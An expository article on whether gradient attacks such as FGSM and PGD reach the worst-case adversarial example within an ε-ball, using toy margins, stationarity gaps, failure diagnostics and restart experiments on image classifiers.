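# Do gradient-based attacks find the optimal adversarial example? Local optima in norm-ball search

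## Attacks inside a norm ball and what an optimal attack is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier err. In the usual demonstration, a change too faint to see makes an image classifier mislabel a photograph it had labeled correctly. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the subject to the groups of Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy, which independently reported the effect in 2013.

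Most programs that construct adversarial examples follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, a measure of its error. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes as each part of the input changes. Because it describes the loss only near the current input, an attack that follows it can stop where no small change increases the loss further, even though another input within the permitted limits has a higher loss. Researchers commonly measure a model's robustness by attacking it, and an attack that misses the higher-loss input makes the model look safer than it is.

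### Scores, margins and the ε-ball

A classifier takes an input x, which for a greyscale image is a list of pixel brightnesses scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and computes one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. The margin m(x) summarises how the true class stands:

m(x) = (score of the true class) − (highest score of any other class)

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of points where the margin is zero, meaning two classes tie.

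A norm ball sets a limit on how much an attacker may alter an input x. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) uses the standard definition, in which the ε-ball around x is the set of inputs x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the norm ‖·‖ is a chosen way of measuring distance. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any single coordinate, so the "ball" is a box and an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε at once. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, so the ball is round and a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others. The same ε therefore allows much larger changes under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2. For example, an image from the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits has 784 pixels, so a corner of its ℓ∞ box is at an ℓ2 distance of √784 · ε = 28ε from the centre. Attackers usually search only the part of the ball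 where every pixel stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still a valid image.

Many attacks use the cross-entropy loss, which training usually minimises, instead of the margin. The network turns its scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If p is the probability of the true class y, the loss is L(x, y) = −log p. It is close to zero when p is close to 1, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. With only two classes, L = log(1 + e^(−m)), so raising the loss is equivalent to lowering the margin. With three or more classes, a change to the input can raise both the loss and the margin.

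### The one-step attack and projected gradient descent

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, with one entry per coordinate. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, +1 or −1 (or 0 where the loss is flat). Multiplying by ε moves each coordinate as far as the ℓ∞ ball allows, so the result is normally a corner of the box. The attack needs one gradient computation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest or best perturbation.

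Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a shorter step many times. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, the update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the current point after t steps, α is the step size, and the gradient is the one at xₜ. The projection Π returns any point that has left the ball to the nearest point inside it. In the ℓ∞ case this is clipping, one coordinate at a time. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with ε = 0.10 and α = 0.04, and the gradient favours a brighter pixel throughout: the steps lead to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.62, which the projection cuts back to 0.60. The starting point x₀ may be x itself or a random point in the ball.

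For the ℓ2 ball, the attack divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives this rule alongside the ℓ∞ one. If the total displacement is then longer than ε, the projection shortens it to ε. The point must also stay within the allowed pixel range, which complicates the projection a little. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that projecting onto the pixel range and then onto the ball at least gives a point that satisfies both constraints.

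The word "descent" is confusing because the update above increases the loss. Some papers maximise a loss, some minimise its negative, and others use the margin or its negative. In every case, the attacker wants a higher loss or a lower margin. A "local optimum" is a point in the ball from which no small permitted change raises the loss or, if the attack uses the margin, lowers the margin.

### Three problems under one name

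"Finding the optimal attack" can mean any of three problems, and an answer to one is not automatically an answer to another.

The highest-loss problem is to find the point in the ball where L is greatest, for a fixed ε. FGSM and PGD are attempts to solve this problem. A variant is to find the point in the ball where the margin is lowest.

The nearest-point problem is to find the smallest ‖x′ − x‖ at which the classifier errs, with no fixed radius. This distance is the minimum adversarial distortion of x. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) divide gradient attacks into "fixed-budget" and "minimum-norm" families according to whether the radius is fixed. They describe a tension between the two aims, since a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation.

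The yes-or-no problem is to decide whether the ball contains any misclassified point, regardless of the size of the loss. This is what a safety engineer would want to know. Marro and Lombardi call an attack exact if it solves its problem to optimality or, for the yes-or-no problem, succeeds whenever a solution exists. All other attacks are heuristic, including FGSM and PGD on neural networks.

The sign of the lowest margin in the ball determines whether the ball contains an adversarial example. If the lowest margin is negative, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is positive, every point in the ball has a positive margin, so none exists. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proves this for arbitrary classifiers. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) also states the verification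 problem as minimising the score difference over the ball and checking the sign of the minimum.

The point with the highest cross-entropy in the ball may be classified correctly even when the ball contains an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues construct a classifier with two inputs and three classes whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the point (0, −1) the scores are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. Within an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.8 around this point, the loss is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the prediction is still correct. The classifier errs at a point in the ball near (0.57, −0.43), where the scores are roughly 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, but the loss there is only about 0.92, compared with 0.97 at (0, −0.2). The loss is higher at (0, −0.2) because both wrong classes score close to class 1. At the adversarial example, class 3 overtakes class 1 but class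 2 falls well below it. The gap in loss can be much larger with many classes. A network with 1,000 classes can spread its probability almost evenly, keep the true class barely in front, and incur a loss near 6.9, while a narrow misclassification between two classes gives a loss of only about 0.7. Even an attack that maximised the loss perfectly would pick the wrong point in both cases, so this failure is separate from getting stuck at a local optimum.

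A solver for the yes-or-no problem can also find the nearest adversarial example if it is called several times. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, did this with a complete verifier, a program that, given enough time, either finds an adversarial example in the ball or proves that none exists. Their search keeps an upper bound, δmax, which starts at the distance of an adversarial example already found by an ordinary attack, and a lower bound, δmin, which starts at zero. It repeatedly tests a radius between the two, lowering δmax if the verifier finds an adversarial example in that ball and raising δmin if it proves there is none. This works because a larger ball contains everything in a smaller one. The search stopped once the bounds were within 0.001 of each other. If each call halves the gap, a starting distance of 0.2 needs eight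 calls.

Running the same search with PGD instead of the verifier takes less computation but proves less. If PGD finds an adversarial example at a given radius, the minimum distortion is no larger than that radius, but if it finds none, the minimum may still be smaller than that radius. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) therefore ran two searches for each input, one with PGD to get an upper bound on the minimum distortion and one with a verifier to get a lower bound. The verifier's proofs of robustness are always valid, but it cannot find a proof for every robust input.

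Comparing the distance to the nearest misclassified point with ε solves the yes-or-no problem, but it doesn't locate the point of highest loss. Once ε exceeds the minimum distortion, the ball extends past the decision boundary, and the loss can keep rising on the far side. The point of highest loss may then lie well beyond the nearest misclassified point, or in a different direction and a different class. Liang and colleagues add that such a ball contains infinitely many equally good solutions for an attacker who cares only about causing an error.

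### The linear case, where one step is enough

For a two-class linear classifier all three problems have exact answers that fit on a few lines. Take two inputs, a margin of 0.6 at x, and weights (0.5, −0.2), so that a perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) gives

m = 0.6 + 0.5δ₁ − 0.2δ₂

Let ε = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so that δ₁ and δ₂ each range from −1 to +1. The two terms do not interact, so the attacker can choose each coordinate separately. Setting δ₁ = −1 removes 0.5 from the margin, and setting δ₂ = +1 removes another 0.2. The worst margin in the ball is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, at the corner (−1, +1), where the classifier errs. In general, the worst margin is m(x) − ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

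FGSM finds this corner. The loss rises as the margin falls, so its gradient points along (−0.5, +0.2), whose signs are (−1, +1). Goodfellow and colleagues observed that the method is exact for logistic regression, the standard two-class linear model. The one-step attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%.

The nearest error in ℓ∞ distance is where the margin falls to zero, at a distance of 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857, with the perturbation (−0.857, +0.857). The scores tie there, and any further movement in the same direction flips the prediction. Even here, the nearest error and the highest-loss point are different points on the same line. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the formula for other norms too. For ℓ2, the divisor is the ordinary length of the weight vector, about 0.539, so the minimum distortion is 0.6/0.539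 ≈ 1.11. With ε = 1, the ℓ∞ ball therefore contains an adversarial example but the ℓ2 ball does not.

On a linear two-class model, PGD reaches the same ℓ∞ corner from any starting point, given enough steps, because the gradient's signs are the same everywhere. Every local optimum of a linear function on a convex region, such as the ℓ∞ box, is also global. With more than two classes, an attacker can solve a separate two-class problem exactly for each rival class and keep the best answer. This procedure solves Robey's three-class example, which is also linear, but maximising the cross-entropy does not.

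Many neural networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The scores of such a network are linear only in patches, and the arithmetic above holds inside one patch. When a perturbation crosses into the next patch, the effective weights change, perhaps in sign, and the corner that looked worst from x may be harmless. FGSM does not account for this change because it computes its only gradient at x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reported in 2015 that their iterative attack, which recomputes the linear approximation at each step, fooled networks with perturbations on average about five times smaller than FGSM's. The comparison favors their attack because they measured size in ℓ2, a norm FGSM is not designed to keep small. PGD also recomputes its gradient, but where it ends depends on where it starts. Each possible end point has a basin of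 attraction, the set of starts that lead there.

### Why an attack can only overstate robustness

Brau and colleagues define robust accuracy as the probability that the classifier is right about an input and keeps the same answer throughout that input's ε-ball. In practice, researchers estimate it on a finite test set by attacking every correctly classified input and counting the inputs for which the attack fails. A successful attack proves that an input is vulnerable, because anyone can check that the new point lies in the ball and run the classifier on it. When an attack fails, the input counts as robust even if an adversarial example exists. The count is therefore at least as large as the true number of robust inputs, so any attack, gradient-based or not, gives an upper bound on the test set's robust accuracy. Running a second attack and counting only the inputs that withstand both can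 lower the bound, but never below the true value.

If a verifier proves the whole ball around an input safe, the input is certainly robust. The share of inputs that are correctly classified and have such a proof is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, closed the gap between the two bounds for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1 in ℓ∞. PGD gave an upper bound of 95.89% on robust accuracy. The exact figure was 95.62%, because PGD had missed adversarial examples for 27 of the 10,000 test images. A weak minimum-norm attack also makes a classifier look more robust than it is, because the distance it returns to the decision boundary can be too long but never too short. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a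 high robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, is not enough to tell a strong defence from a weak attack.

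## How a projected gradient attack gets stuck

Without a limit on the perturbation, PGD would stop making progress only where the gradient is zero. In a box, it can also stop at the boundary while the gradient is still large, because the projection undoes each step. In the earlier example, the projection cut a pixel back to 0.60, and it will do the same after every later step that brightens the pixel, however large the gradient is.

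The perturbation δ is the difference between the current point and the original input x. In the ℓ∞ box, δ is a stationary point if, in every coordinate, either the gradient is zero or δ is at its limit and the gradient points further out. The global optimum is the point with the highest loss in the ball. When the loss is smooth, every local optimum, including the global one, is stationary. Some stationary points are not local optima, because the gradient is also zero at a strict local minimum of the loss, where every small move would help the attacker. A corner of the box where every entry of the gradient is non-zero and points outward is always a local optimum, since any small permitted move lowers the loss.

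Runs tend to end on the boundary of the ball. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) proves this for wide networks with one hidden layer, attacked within a small round ball. With high probability the gradient does not vanish anywhere inside such a ball, so a run with small enough steps keeps moving until it nears an optimum on the boundary. PGD stops at a boundary point if the gradient points straight outward. The theorem does not cover deep networks, but the paper reports that PGD also ends on the boundary for most samples in ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on the output of such attacks.

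### A one-dimensional example

Take a classifier with two classes, a single input and three ReLU units, whose margin is

m(δ) = 0.5 − 0.3·max(δ, 0) + 0.2·max(−δ, 0) − 2·max(−δ − 0.5, 0)

and let ε = 1, so that δ ranges from −1 to 1. The margin at the original input is 0.5. To the right it falls gently, reaching 0.2 at δ = 1. To the left it first rises, to 0.6 at δ = −0.5, and then drops steeply to −0.3 at δ = −1. Both ends of the interval are local optima for the attacker. Only the left end is the global optimum, and only there does the classifier err.

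An attack that starts at δ = 0 moves right because the margin falls in that direction. With steps of 0.1, it reaches δ = 1 after ten steps. The projection cancels every later step, so a thousand steps give the same answer as ten. FGSM reaches the same wrong end in one step.

The ridge at −0.5 divides the two basins of attraction. Every start above it leads to the right end, and every start below it leads to the left end. The step size makes no difference, since each step leads away from the ridge. A start drawn uniformly from the interval falls below −0.5 with probability 0.5/2, or 25%, so at least one of ten independent starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

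Whether the right end is a bad place to stop depends on the radius:

| ε | Margin at the right end | Margin at the left end | Random starts that end on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 8% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 19% |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 25% |
| 1.8 | −0.04 | −1.74 | 36% |

Up to ε ≈ 0.667, the attack from δ = 0 finds the global optimum. Beyond that radius, the left end of the ball has a lower margin than the right, and from 0.833, the distance to the nearest adversarial example, the left end is misclassified. The attack from δ = 0 finds no adversarial example until ε exceeds 1.667, when the right end is misclassified too. Above that radius, the attack finds an adversarial example from every starting point, although runs that end on the right are still far from the lowest margin in the ball. Someone who enlarged the ball until the attack from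 δ = 0 succeeded would report a minimum distortion of 1.667, twice the true value.

Even a linear classifier can have local optima of this kind. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) describe one with a single input and three classes. One rival class gains on the true class towards the right end of the interval and the other gains towards the left, but only the second overtakes it within the ball. The margin is the true class's score minus the larger of the two rival scores, so it can peak in the middle and fall towards both ends. A random start succeeds half the time, and two starts succeed 75% of the time. They then drew a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases, and in 92.39% when only one rival class could overtake the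 true one. They also show that for deeper networks, even attacking each rival class separately no longer guarantees the best result.

More inputs can make the good basin much smaller. If a margin were the sum of ten terms like the one above, one per pixel, it would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 local optima. PGD with sign steps would treat each pixel independently, and a random start would reach the best corner with probability 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. The margins of real networks do not separate neatly into one term per pixel, and an attacker may need only some of the pixels to move in the right direction.

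### Measuring whether a run has reached a stationary point

Nobody can plot the margin over 784 pixels, but one extra line of arithmetic shows how close a run is to being stationary. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation δ. If the loss were linear, moving to another perturbation δ′ would raise it by ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩, which is the change in each coordinate times the gradient there, added up. The measure is the largest such rise available in the box:

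c(δ) = max ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩ = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩

The second form follows because the best δ′ sets each coordinate to +ε or −ε according to the sign of g. Optimisation researchers call this quantity the Frank–Wolfe gap, after a 1956 algorithm. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) introduced it to adversarial attacks as the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC) in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*.

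Each coordinate contributes ε|gᵢ| − δᵢgᵢ to the total, which is never negative and is zero only if gᵢ is zero or δᵢ is at the limit towards which gᵢ points. The sum is therefore zero exactly at the stationary points defined above. For an ℓ2 ball, ‖g‖₂ replaces ‖g‖₁. The formula assumes that the whole box is available, which is often false for images. A black pixel cannot get darker, so if the gradient points towards a darker value, that pixel adds ε|gᵢ| to the total however long the attack runs. The maximum should then be over only the valid part of the box.

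In the one-dimensional example, take the loss to be −m. At δ = 0.2 the gradient is 0.3 and c = 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24, which is exactly how much further the margin can fall before the right end. At δ = 1, c = 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. At δ = −1 the gradient is −1.8 and c = 1.8 − 1.8 = 0. The margins at these two ends differ by 0.5, so c = 0 shows that the run is at a stationary point but not whether a better point exists elsewhere in the ball.

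If the loss is concave (never curving upward) on some convex region around the current point, the attacker can raise the loss by at most c within that region. If the region is the whole ball, c = 0 proves global optimality. Lacoste-Julien (2016) states the equivalent result for minimisation in *Convergence Rate of Frank-Wolfe for Non-Convex Objectives*. *Frank-Wolfe and friends* (2021), a survey of these methods, gives the corresponding result for convex minimisation. In the example, however, the loss has a dip at δ = −0.5, so it is not concave on any region containing both ends.

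Convergence theorems for non-convex problems have the same limitation. Lacoste-Julien proves that the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly moves towards the corner that attains the maximum in the formula for c, brings the gap below a tolerance η within a number of steps proportional to 1/η². He lists comparable rates for projected gradient methods, though these rates use slightly different measures of stationarity. A longer run therefore brings the attacker closer to some stationary point, but the theorems don't guarantee which one.

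Experiments by Wang and colleagues fit this reading. They attacked an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and sorted the attacked images into 20 groups by c. The network had lower accuracy and higher loss on the groups with lower c, in a roughly linear relationship, and Wang and colleagues concluded that an attack is stronger the closer c is to zero. The comparison supports the claim that runs near a stationary point do more damage than runs that have not yet converged. It does not show how far the converged runs were from the global optimum, because measuring that would have required an exact solver.

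ReLU networks complicate this because their gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For example, two ReLU units can produce a loss of −|δ − 0.33| on the interval from −1 to 1, which peaks at 0.33. Just to the left of the peak the gradient is +1 and c is about 0.67, and just to the right the gradient is −1 and c is about 1.33, so c stays large however close the run gets to the peak. *Frank-Wolfe with Moreau Envelope Smoothing for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) explains that a zero gap is equivalent to stationarity only when the function is differentiable. The paper replaces the non-smooth part of a function with a smooth approximation, and it warns that the gap of the smoothed problem does not automatically measure stationarity in the original.

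### Failures that resemble a local optimum

An attack may end on a correctly classified point because it reached a local optimum or because something else went wrong. The remedy depends on the cause, so the cause is worth identifying.

The run may have stopped too early. In the example, a run that starts at δ = −0.6, inside the good basin, and takes 20 steps of 0.01 ends at −0.8 with a margin of 0.06, just short of the adversarial region, and c is still 0.36. Four more steps would have succeeded. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) catalogues six kinds of failure and proposes an automatic test for each. The test for this one checks the history of the loss and raises a flag if at least 1% of the total improvement came in the last ten steps. The paper mentions two published defences whose evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps of PGD.

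*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024), a study of a popular method for training robust models, treats a large value of c after many steps as a sign of a different difficulty, a rugged loss surface. For one-dimensional inputs, the paper argues that if the steps are long enough in total to reach the edge of the ball and c is still above zero, the steps cannot all have pointed the same way.

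Goyal and Chaudhari (2026), in *Binary Iterative Method for Non-targeted Adversarial Attack*, object that an attack with fixed steps need not end near any local optimum. They propose a first step of length ε and halve the length each time. This is meant to improve convergence, but it would not move the run in the example out of the wrong basin. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their method cut the accuracy of an older network, Inception V3, to 0.9%, compared with 2.5% for an iterative attack with fixed steps. This is weak evidence because steps of ε, ε/2, ε/4 and so on add up to almost 2ε, and the published algorithm has no projection, so its perturbations can be nearly twice as large as the nominal limit.

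A fixed step size can also make a run cycle. With the loss −|δ − 0.33| and steps of 0.1, a run that reaches 0.3 alternates between 0.4 and 0.3 indefinitely. Plain PGD computes its next step from the current point alone, so a run that returns to an earlier point must repeat everything that followed. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, often found such cycles on the boundary of the ℓ∞ box and never in its interior. They detect cycles by storing a short fingerprint of each perturbation and checking for repeats. In one run on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7. For vectors of +1s and −1s, that means about 15% of the coordinates reversed direction at every step. The others must have been held at their limits, or the run could not have returned to the same point.

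Doldo and colleagues stop the attack early when a point repeats, which saves computation without changing the result. A repeated point proves that the run will never succeed, but the ball may still contain an adversarial example, because their algorithm starts each attack from the unperturbed image and a run from elsewhere may end in another basin. Cycling does the most harm when the adversarial region is narrower than one step, since a run can then jump back and forth across it. Smaller steps or momentum can break the loop.

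Gradients can also be too small for the computer to represent. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the gradient of the margin times −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. At a margin of 20, the factor 1 − p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which is harmless because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. At a margin of 200, it is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attack does not move. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD accomplished little. Dividing all the scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged, made the attack work much better.

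The stationarity measure cannot detect this failure because c is zero whenever g is zero, so a run that never left its starting point looks perfectly converged. Pintor and colleagues therefore check the size of the gradient at the original input before running the attack. Small gradients are one form of gradient masking, which can also arise from components that have no useful gradient.

The remaining possibility is that the attack has maximized the wrong loss. In the three-class example of Robey and colleagues, the point of highest cross-entropy is correctly classified even though the ball contains an adversarial example. Croce and Hein note that a margin-based loss avoids this problem, so a simple check is to switch to one at the attack's end point. In Robey's example, an attack that starts from the point of highest cross-entropy, (0, −0.2), and lowers the margin moves along the edge of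 the ball to the adversarial example near (0.57, −0.43).

Local optima are harder to test for. Pintor and colleagues suggest removing the limit on the perturbation and running the attack again. Misclassified inputs exist once the search covers all possible images, so a failure then means that the attack is stuck, perhaps in a flat region. This test detects bad optima inside the space of inputs, but it can miss one that exists only because the edge of the ball stopped the run. In the one-dimensional example, the attack at ε = 1 is stuck, but without a limit the run from δ = 0 continues to the right, crosses the decision boundary at 1.667 and succeeds. Pintor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack may still succeed even when none of their tests detects a problem.

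### An "eight" that was also a "two"

In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) describe an adversarial example that PGD missed. They trained a mid-sized convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with a method that makes robustness easier to prove. They then attacked the 1,365th test image, an "eight", at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. PGD took 200 steps from each of 10 random starts, and the network still classified the worst image PGD found as an "eight". A complete verifier found another image within the same limits that the network classified as a "two".

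They plotted the loss on the plane that contains the original image, PGD's best image and the verifier's image. On this plane, the adversarial region occupies only a corner of the ball. They attribute PGD's failure to two factors. First, unless the step size shrinks far enough, the projection makes the run bounce between the edges without hitting the corner. Second, over a large part of the ball, the gradient points away from the corner and towards the region where PGD ended up.

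Only the second factor involves basins, like the right-hand slope in the one-dimensional example. The first is a step-size failure, closer to cycling, and the projection alone does not explain it. When the signs of the gradient stay the same, clipping puts a run exactly on a corner of the box, as in the pixel example above. A run can keep missing the corner only if the signs change within about a step's length of it. The plot alone cannot separate the two effects, but repeating the attack with shrinking steps would help. The plot also covers only two of the image's 784 dimensions, and Gowal and colleagues present their explanation as qualitative.

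The ten failed starts are only weak evidence about the size of the basin that leads to the "two". If a tenth of all starting points were in that basin, ten random starts would still all miss it 35% of the time.

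## The argument that gradient attacks come close enough

A missed adversarial example like the "two" proves that PGD can fail, but such failures may be rare. Mądry and colleagues gave the best-known argument that PGD usually comes close to the optimum. They started PGD from a very large number of random points around the same image. The runs reached similar losses, and none did much better than the rest. They inferred that other first-order attacks, which use only the gradient of the loss, would not find much better optima either. If so, a network that withstands PGD should withstand every first-order attack, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

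### The restart experiment

Mądry and colleagues tested attacks on five images from the MNIST test set and five from the CIFAR-10 test set. For each dataset they attacked two networks, one trained normally and one trained adversarially against PGD. They launched 10⁵ runs per image and network, each from a uniformly random point in the ℓ∞ ball, and continued each run until the loss stopped rising. For each image and network, the final losses formed a narrow cluster without outliers. Adversarial training moved the clusters to much lower losses. In batches of 20 runs, the loss rose similarly from every start and levelled off after a few steps.

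The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as two random points in the ball. For 784 pixels and ε = 0.3, the MNIST training radius, that is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.9, compared with 8.4 from the centre of the ball to a corner. The angles between pairs of end points were close to 90°, as they would be for unrelated directions in so many dimensions. On the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball therefore seems to contain many separate peaks of similar height. Some perturbations pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a linear approximation there would have predicted a lower loss.

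Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, also found an early plateau when running PGD on small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The loss levelled off within 20 steps in tests on 3,000 correctly classified images per network. However, the average loss curves looked alike for adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially. A flat curve is a sign that the runs have converged, but it is little guide to how many inputs are vulnerable. Doldo and colleagues warn that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to estimate robustness accurately.

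The original MNIST results are consistent with that warning. The adversarially trained network had 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps from one start, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. About 390 of the 10,000 test images looked robust at first but were vulnerable to the same attack with more steps and restarts.

### What similar losses leave open

Robust accuracy depends only on whether an attack causes a misclassification, so a small difference in loss can decide whether an input counts as robust. With two classes, the decision boundary is at a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. Suppose every run on some image ends with a loss between 0.65 and 0.69. An optimum with a loss of 0.70 would be only slightly higher, but it would be an adversarial example and the others would not.

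Restarts also measure how often a random start leads to a better optimum, not how much better that optimum is. If none of 10⁵ independent runs finds a better optimum, then with 95% confidence its basin of attraction fills less than 3 in 100,000 of the ball's volume. In many dimensions, a basin with so little volume can still span most of the ball's width. For example, a box that spans 98.5% of the ball's width in each of 784 coordinates has only about seven millionths of the ball's volume, and 10⁵ random starts would all miss it about half the time. Real basins are not boxes, but the same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out a wide basin by sampling.

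Five images per dataset is also a small sample. If 45% of a dataset's images had a hidden optimum of this kind, a random sample of five would still contain none of them about 5% of the time.

Mądry and colleagues qualify most of their claims. They call the claim about other first-order attacks a conjecture, and they write that their experiment does not rule out isolated maxima with much larger values. They claim only that first-order methods have trouble finding such maxima. *Practical Convex Formulation of Robust One-hidden-layer Neural Network Training* (2021) objects to the word "universal" because, without a concave loss, PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

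### Ten copies of the one-dimensional margin

The inference from "the optima found are similar" to "the best optimum is similar" can fail even after 10⁵ restarts. Take ten inputs with ε = 1, and add ten copies of the one-dimensional margin m from the previous section to a constant of 2.9:

M(δ) = 2.9 + m(δ₁) + m(δ₂) + … + m(δ₁₀)

Each coordinate adds 0.2 to the margin if it ends on the right and subtracts 0.3 if it ends on the left. If k coordinates end on the left, the final margin is 4.9 − 0.5k, which is negative only when k = 10. As before, all ten must start in the left quarter of their range, so a run succeeds with probability 4⁻¹⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁻⁷.

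| Coordinates that end on the left | Final margin | Expected runs out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 5,631 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 18,771 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 28,157 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 25,028 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 14,600 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 5,840 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1,622 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 309 |
| 8 | 0.9 | 39 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| 10 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

The final margins average 3.65, and 98% of them lie between 2.4 and 4.9. The best margin in 10⁵ restarts is typically 0.4, so a tester would report the input as robust. The chance that at least one of those restarts succeeds is about 9%, and the tester would need roughly 727,000 restarts to raise that chance to 50%.

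An attacker who ignores gradients can do much better here by starting from any corner, moving one coordinate at a time to its other end, and keeping each change that lowers the margin. This finds the adversarial example after at most ten trials. Even if the conjecture about first-order attacks were true of some network, that network could still be vulnerable to other kinds of search.

A suspicious tester might notice the thin tail of runs with margins below 1. Other margins leave no such clue. Let S be the sum of the ten coordinates, and take the margin

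1 − 0.05·S − max(−S − 7.725, 0)

Almost every run moves all ten coordinates to the right and ends with a margin of exactly 0.5. Runs that start where S is below −7.725, a region with about a millionth of the ball's volume, end at the opposite corner with a margin of −0.775. There is about a 90% chance that 10⁵ restarts would all return a margin of 0.5, so the tester would see no outliers.

Both margins are constructed examples. They show that concentration alone cannot establish that the best optimum is close, but they do not show that trained networks behave this way.

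### Whether other gradient attacks do no better

Mądry and colleagues also tried other attacks on their adversarially trained networks. One used a loss proposed by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, which compares scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. On MNIST, accuracy was 94.0% after 40 steps with this loss from a single start, compared with 93.2% under ordinary PGD. On CIFAR-10, it was 46.8% after 30 steps with this loss, compared with 45.8% after 20 steps of ordinary PGD. These results fit the conjecture but test it weakly, because the attack with the Carlini–Wagner loss also used PGD to search for adversarial examples. Most of the remaining tests transferred adversarial examples from other networks, which is usually a weaker attack.

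Adversarial training can also protect a network against one attack without making it robust to others. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network on examples from FGSM, the one-step attack. It classified 95.1% of FGSM's adversarial examples correctly, but seven steps of PGD, which is also a first-order attack, reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. They explain that FGSM produces a very restricted set of examples, which the network can overfit. Running PGD with more restarts cannot show whether a network trained against PGD has adapted to it in a similar way.

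*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) presents a first-order attack that improves on AutoAttack by choosing better target classes. AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, even on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. MALT considers the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes. For each, it divides the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score by the length of the gap's gradient. For a linear classifier, this ratio is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary with that class. MALT then runs a version of PGD against the nine classes with the smallest ratios.

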